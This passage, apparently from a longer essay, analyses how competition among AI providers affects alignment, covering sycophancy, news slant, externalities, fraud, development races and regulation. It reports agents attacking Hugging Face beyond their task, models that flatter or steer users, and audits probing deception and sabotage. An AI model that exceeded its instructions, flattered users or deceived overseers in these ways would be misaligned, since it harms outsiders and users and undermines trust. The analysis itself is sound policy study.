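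The result depends on how many users are inattentive. If fewer than one in five were inattentive, the commissions would reduce the subscription price by less than 2, the cost of checking. Users who knew about the steering would then prefer the honest assistant, and it could win the market.

In this example, the experts pay less because others pay too much, so they have little reason to object. This weakens the common reply that expert buyers keep providers honest for everyone. Experts do more good when they can't avoid a flaw by themselves. If a hospital tests a model and finds it inaccurate, it will buy another, so a provider that offers everyone the same model has to improve it for everyone to keep the hospital.

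Personalization can remove this protection, because a provider that tailors its models can give the hospital an accurate one and less careful users one that flatters them. Separate offers protected users in the personalized game because each user could recognise a better offer. Users who can't recognise one may be safer sharing a model with people who can.

### The comparison with news

Economists have studied a similar problem in news markets, where people also choose among sources whose accuracy they can't easily check. In 2005, Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer published a model of readers who want the truth but also like news that fits their beliefs. If all readers share the same belief, competition lowers newspaper prices but doesn't reduce their slant. If readers disagree, competition can increase the slant.

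Suppose newspapers report on a policy whose true effect is 0, while readers' beliefs about it are spread evenly from −10 to 10. A reader who cares equally about truth and agreement prefers a report halfway between the truth and their own belief, so someone who believes the effect is 10 prefers a report of 5. A single newspaper that wanted to keep all these readers would report 0. Two competing newspapers move apart, because the more they differ, the less they have to compete on price. In the model, they write as if for readers at −15 and 15, and report −7.5 and 7.5.

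These reports are more slanted than even the most extreme readers would like. Only a quarter of readers, those whose beliefs lie beyond 7.5 in either direction, get a report closer to their taste than the single newspaper's, which had a slant of 0. Competition has produced variety, but the other three quarters would have liked the single newspaper's content better.

A reader who buys both newspapers can average their reports and recover the true figure. Mullainathan and Shleifer see this as a benefit of readers having different beliefs, since it gives a conscientious reader opposite slants to compare. AI assistants may not offer this benefit, because rival assistants that remember a user's opinions can each give her the exact slant she likes, and she may get the same slant from both.

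The market results measure only how a user's decisions turn out, not how much she enjoys being agreed with. If she chooses a model because it agrees with her and then makes worse decisions, she falls short of her benchmark. Someone who uses an assistant mainly for company could reasonably object that the results don't measure what she wants from it.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro offer a more hopeful account in a 2006 paper. They show that news sources may tell people what they already believe even if people want only the truth, because people sensibly trust a source less when it contradicts something they have good grounds to believe. They also show that competition can make the sources more accurate in this case.

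Suppose a user thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. She also thinks a model is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or mediocre, meaning right 60% of the time. If the model answers that the claim is true, Bayes's rule raises her probability that it is excellent from 50% to 59%. If it answers that the claim is false, that probability falls to 31%. So when the claim is false, an excellent model loses some of her trust by answering correctly, even though she has made no error and doesn't want flattery.

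Learning the truth can restore that trust. If she later learns that the claim was false, her probability that the model is excellent rises to 62.5% if it told her so, and falls to zero if it did not. A provider that wants her trust therefore does better on average by telling her the truth, as long as the chance that she finds out is above about 31%. If each rival has an independent 20% chance of giving her convincing evidence, agreeing with her is still the better strategy when there is one rival, but honesty is better when there are two, because the chance that she finds out rises to 36%.

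Gentzkow and Shapiro also argued in 2008 that a story is harder to suppress when there are more independent news sources, because a government or company has to silence every one that might publish it. But they acknowledged that the case for competition is weaker when the audience wants slanted news. Competition can then supply more of it, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model.

Which account fits AI better probably depends on what the user asks. A programmer usually finds out within minutes whether a model's code runs, so she quickly stops trusting a model that tells her what she wants to hear. Someone who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother may never learn what would have happened if he had called, so he may not notice if a model only told him what he wanted to hear.

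### Random and systematic error

One of the single-user theorems, the quantal response version, allows for a user who sometimes fails to take the action that looks best to her. It assumes that her estimates of each action's value are correct given what she has heard and that only her final choice is random. It therefore does not cover users who fall for flattery.

Suppose treatment A is worth 0.7 to a doctor and treatment B is worth 0.5, and that λ, which measures how reliably she picks the treatment that looks better, is 10. With correct estimates, she chooses A 88% of the time and loses about 0.02 on average. Suppose a persuasive model then convinces her that B is worth 0.8. She chooses B 73% of the time and loses about 0.15. If she becomes more careful and λ rises to 50, she loses almost nothing when her estimates are correct. But when she holds the false belief, her loss rises to about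 0.20, because she acts on it nearly every time.

The version in which she picks one model still works if she makes some systematic errors. Suppose she misjudges the value of any model by at most η, but correctly uses the one she picks. Let b again be her benchmark and V her expected utility in equilibrium. If V were more than 2η below b, she would still recognise the ideal rule as an improvement, since she could underrate it by at most η and overrate her current model by at most η. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so her utility is at least b minus the larger of 2ε and 2η. This extension is not in the paper.

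If ε and η are both 0.05, she loses at most 0.1, the same limit as if she judged every model perfectly. If η is 0.3, she could lose up to 0.6. But η has to cover the model she would overrate most, of all those a provider could offer. Providers have a reason to look for that model, and training on users' votes can produce it even if nobody intends to deceive. The typical error that researchers measure on today's models may therefore be much smaller than η.

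## People outside the transaction

The market results cover decisions that users make for themselves. Collina and colleagues assume that each user's utility depends only on her own action and the state of the world, so one user's action never affects another user. The results also leave out people who don't consult a model.

Suppose two doctors each treat a patient with an infection. A narrow antibiotic is worth 50 points to the patient. A broad one is worth 60 against one kind of infection and 30 against another, and the two kinds are equally common. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless a source is given.) Without advice, the doctors prescribe the narrow drug, because the broad one is worth only 45 on average. Then the makers of the two drugs launch models whose biases cancel, as they did for the makers of drugs A and B, so both doctors learn which infection they are treating.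 Each now prescribes the broad drug half the time, and her patient gets 55 on average instead of 50.

But broad antibiotics make resistant bacteria more common. Suppose a stranger in the local hospital loses 20 points on average from each broad prescription. The two patients together gain 10 points, and the stranger loses 20. This happens in every equilibrium, because a doctor can reach her benchmark only by prescribing the broad drug whenever it suits her patient better. The stranger would have been better off if competition had failed and the doctors had learned nothing.

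A provider that cared about the stranger could do little. If a public health agency offered a model that concealed which infection the patient had, the doctors would use another model. But a doctor who gave the stranger's loss more than half the weight of her own patient's would prefer the narrow drug, and competing models would serve that preference just as well. The assumption about utility allows her to count the stranger's loss, because the harm depends only on her own action.

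It doesn't allow for harm between users. Suppose each broad prescription takes 20 points from the other doctor's patient instead. Each patient gains 5 from better advice and loses 10 to the other doctor's prescriptions, so both end up with 45, less than the 50 they had before the doctors had the models. Neither doctor can improve on this alone, since giving up the broad drug would only hurt her own patient, so the doctors need an agreement, which better advice can't give them.

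### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment. A directly aligned AI system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, while a socially aligned one pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them. The market theorems are about direct alignment, with the users in the operator's place.

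In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it also increases political polarization. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind, the system is doing what he wants and only social alignment has failed. Better engineering could help only in the first case.

Social alignment allows some externalities. A company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and society accepts this because consumers benefit. Society also doesn't always have a clear preference. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule short of dictatorship can reliably turn everyone's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B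 compares with C. A system is then socially aligned if it never goes against a ranking that people generally agree on. Most people agree, for example, that an AI system shouldn't help to defraud pensioners, but they disagree about who should win an election.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

A swindler who wants a convincing fake letter from a bank is also a user, and he wants the model that writes the best one. He needs only one provider to comply, just as the doctor needed only one with the right incentives to inform her, so careful providers can stop him only if all the others refuse too. Suppose six providers each block 90% of fraudulent requests and their failures are independent. If he tries all six, he gets help with 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, of his requests. If all six failed on the same requests, he would get help with only 10%. Shared errors weaken the case for market alignment, but here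 they would protect his victims.

He may not need a company's permission. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, mentions safety advocates' concern about models that people can download and customise until few guardrails are left.

Sometimes an outsider suffers harm that no user wanted. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. Direct and social alignment both failed here. An AI company has its own reason to prevent such attacks, because customers don't want agents that exceed their instructions. But it bears only part of the harm when its agents damage somebody else's systems.

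### Elections and public information

Providers can sell good AI speechwriters to two opposing campaigns, but only one candidate can win. Suppose each campaign values a win at 100, starts with an even chance, and can spend 30 on AI persuasion. If only one spends, its chance of winning rises to 90%. Each campaign is then better off spending, whatever the other does. After subtracting the 30, it can expect 60 instead of 50 if its opponent doesn't spend, and 20 instead of 10 if its opponent does. So both spend, and each ends up 30 poorer with the same chance of winning as before. Both providers have served their customers well. Voters receive more persuasion, and in El and Zou's experiments, training models to win votes also increased the share of campaign messages containing disinformation.

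Voters also have little reason to pay for accuracy. Suppose electing the better candidate is worth 1,000 to each of a million citizens, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. In expectation, voting correctly is worth 0.001 to the voter and 1,000 to all the citizens together. If she enjoys slanted news even slightly, she loses almost nothing by choosing an assistant that supplies it, and the same is true of every other voter.

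In that example, the citizens agree on which candidate is better. If they disagree, giving every voter perfect information still doesn't settle who should win. But people who can't accept each other's candidates can often accept a fair procedure, such as an honest count. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly proposes that, because people hold different beliefs about value, AI alignment needs principles that treat them fairly and have widespread support. Users choosing assistants privately can't produce such principles, because each user chooses only for herself.

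### The development race

Competition can also affect how carefully companies build their models. Suppose two companies would each earn 50 from a new model. Either can skip some safety tests and release sooner, which takes 20 from its rival if the rival doesn't do the same. Each untested model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the public 10,000 and each company 1,000 in lost trust. So each company that skips the tests costs the public 100 and each company 10 on average. The table shows a company's expected profit.

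| | The rival tests fully | The rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fully | 50 | 20 |
| Skips tests | 60 | 30 |

Each company does better by skipping tests, whatever the other does, so both earn 30 when they could have earned 50, and the public's expected loss is 200. The same kind of dilemma led the two hospital groups to inform their doctors, but here most of the people who bear the loss are not the companies' customers. A single customer who insisted on full testing would hardly reduce her own risk.

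In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. It says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

A change in Anthropic's own policy fits this account. In February 2026, Semafor reported, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But such a policy protects the public least when competitors are closest to each other.

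### Does rivalry make AI safer?

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, sycophancy and other misbehaviour. A second model scores the results. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. He credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI.

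xAI, the exception, competes in the same market, so rivalry by itself evidently doesn't produce the same care in every company. Falling scores during a period of competition also don't show what would have happened with less of it. Developers use Petri's scores as a target, so they may improve the audited behaviour faster than the rest. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue as capabilities grow.

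Rinehart's deeper argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies discover safety by trying things and correcting mistakes. If that is right, halting development also halts the learning that makes it safer. Amodei accepts part of this. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. But he believes researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. So he and Rinehart mainly disagree about whether researchers need ever more capable models to learn how to make AI safe.

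In *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, Barnett (2024) expects market forces and regulation to influence AI systems' values more than developers' intentions do, because companies lose customers they ignore and face penalties if they break the law. If he is right, people should worry less about the character of a few executives and more about market structure and institutions. He assumes that researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, and he concedes that economies of scale may leave a few companies in control of the industry. Because he relies on regulation as well as market forces, his argument doesn't support leaving safety to competition alone.

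Much of the disagreement comes from treating customers' safety and other people's safety as the same thing. Suppose a test costs a company 100 and prevents expected losses of 120 to its customers and 500 to other people. Customers would pay for the test, so a competitive company runs it, and other people are protected at no charge. If the test saves customers only 60, the company doesn't run it, even though it would prevent 560 in total expected losses.

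Preventing an agent from deleting its user's files, inventing sources or leaking her data mainly protects the user. Refusing to write a profitable scam protects people outside the transaction, as does taking extra time before using a new model to build its successor. Petri's audits test for both sycophancy, which harms the user, and misuse, which usually harms someone else. An overall improvement in the scores therefore doesn't show how well competition protects outsiders.

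Competition for employees could protect people outside the transaction, because engineers may care about people who will never buy the product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He writes that those companies almost always then take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. However, this evidence is his account of his own company, and the effect protects outsiders only to the extent that engineers care about them.

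The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that recruits who want to fit in may cite whatever they think Anthropic likes to hear. He also objects that this strategy works best when a company stays near the front, and that staying there pushes its rivals to build powerful systems faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

### What followed the call for coordination

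In his September essay, Amodei argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and need government support. Competition law is an obvious difficulty, because an agreement among rivals to delay products can look like a cartel.

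Some cooperation was already under way. Kitson's (2026) *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* reports that OpenAI said in September it had been working with Google and Anthropic for several weeks. Later that month, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the first deadlines. The signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

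Anthropic also slowed down somewhat voluntarily. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next major model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it plans to test a 14-day wait before using a new model in research on later ones. Competition evidently leaves room for some restraint, but Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long as the voluntary one.

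The commitment to outside evaluators has been hard to carry out fully. According to thezvi, companies have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. This is another drawback of competition, since a company with no competitors would have less reason to hide its methods.

Congress had passed no law by the start of December, eleven weeks after the first essay, according to Ya Libnan. But California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Some critics want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

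### Liability and common rules

Liability makes a company pay for harm to people who never chose its product. In the testing example, a company gains 10 by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. The public's expected loss is 100, so a court that made the company pay more than a tenth of the damage would remove its incentive to skip them. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

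Liability works less well for very large accidents. If the company would go bankrupt after paying 500, the threat costs it only 5 on average, and it still skips the tests. Victims must also be able to trace the harm to a particular company. A business that loses money to an AI agent's attack may manage this, but a citizen who thinks synthetic propaganda changed an election almost certainly can't. Amodei, whose second essay thezvi quotes on this point, wants regulation in addition to liability, and doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

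A common rule can take effect before an accident happens. If both companies in the example have to run the tests, each earns 50 instead of 30, and the public avoids the expected loss of 200. Both companies therefore have a selfish reason to support the rule, even though neither would run the tests alone. A voluntary agreement is more fragile because each company still gains by breaking it. InfoCom reports Amodei's view that one company backing away from its commitments is enough to endanger the public.

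Somebody also has to set the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The episode shows that a government can stop a release quickly, but the public had little say in when or why. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and encourage competition.

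A legislature can also settle questions that people would disagree about however much information they had, such as how much antibiotic resistance to tolerate or what campaigns must disclose about AI-written messages. The procedure matters more here than in a market because those who lose the vote still have to live with the result.

### The cost of rules that reach too far

A rule that protects outsiders can still take away choices that harm nobody. If a government banned the broad antibiotic, it would protect the stranger but deny the drug to a few very ill patients who gain 40 points from it, twice the stranger's loss. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes instead of bans in cases like this. If doctors or their patients had to pay a charge equivalent to 20 points, the ordinary patients who gain only 10 would get the narrow drug and the very ill would still get the broad one. The government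 would have to estimate the harm, but it wouldn't have to decide what each patient needs.

A rule about the user's own affairs has a weaker justification. If a regulator required every medical model to recommend the treatment with the longest expected survival, the doctor whose patients put comfort first could no longer get the advice she wants from any provider, and no outsider would be safer.

Rules can reduce variety even if they don't mention values. Ya Libnan quotes David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, who calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. These are the models most likely to serve unusual needs. In the earlier example, cheap fine-tuning cut the cost of a comfort-first medical model to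 600 a year, so 30 doctors could support it. If the model also needed an audit costing 3,000 a year, it would take 180 doctors. For a general model with a million users, the same audit would add only 0.003 per user a year.

Differing local rules have a similar effect. In a December debate, the industry representative Matt Schruers warned that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A single national standard would avoid this, but it could prevent states from responding to new dangers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors now wants states to be free to set stricter rules (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State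 AI*). This would protect local choices but leave companies with several sets of requirements.

Lawmakers could reduce the burden by auditing powerful base models once and exempting the small models that others build on them. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. A version that ranks comfort above survival may cost about as much to make as one that helps with cyberattacks, so an exemption based on size or cost would cover both. Exempting only changes that leave the safeguards intact would separate the two better, if a cheap test could confirm that the safeguards remain.
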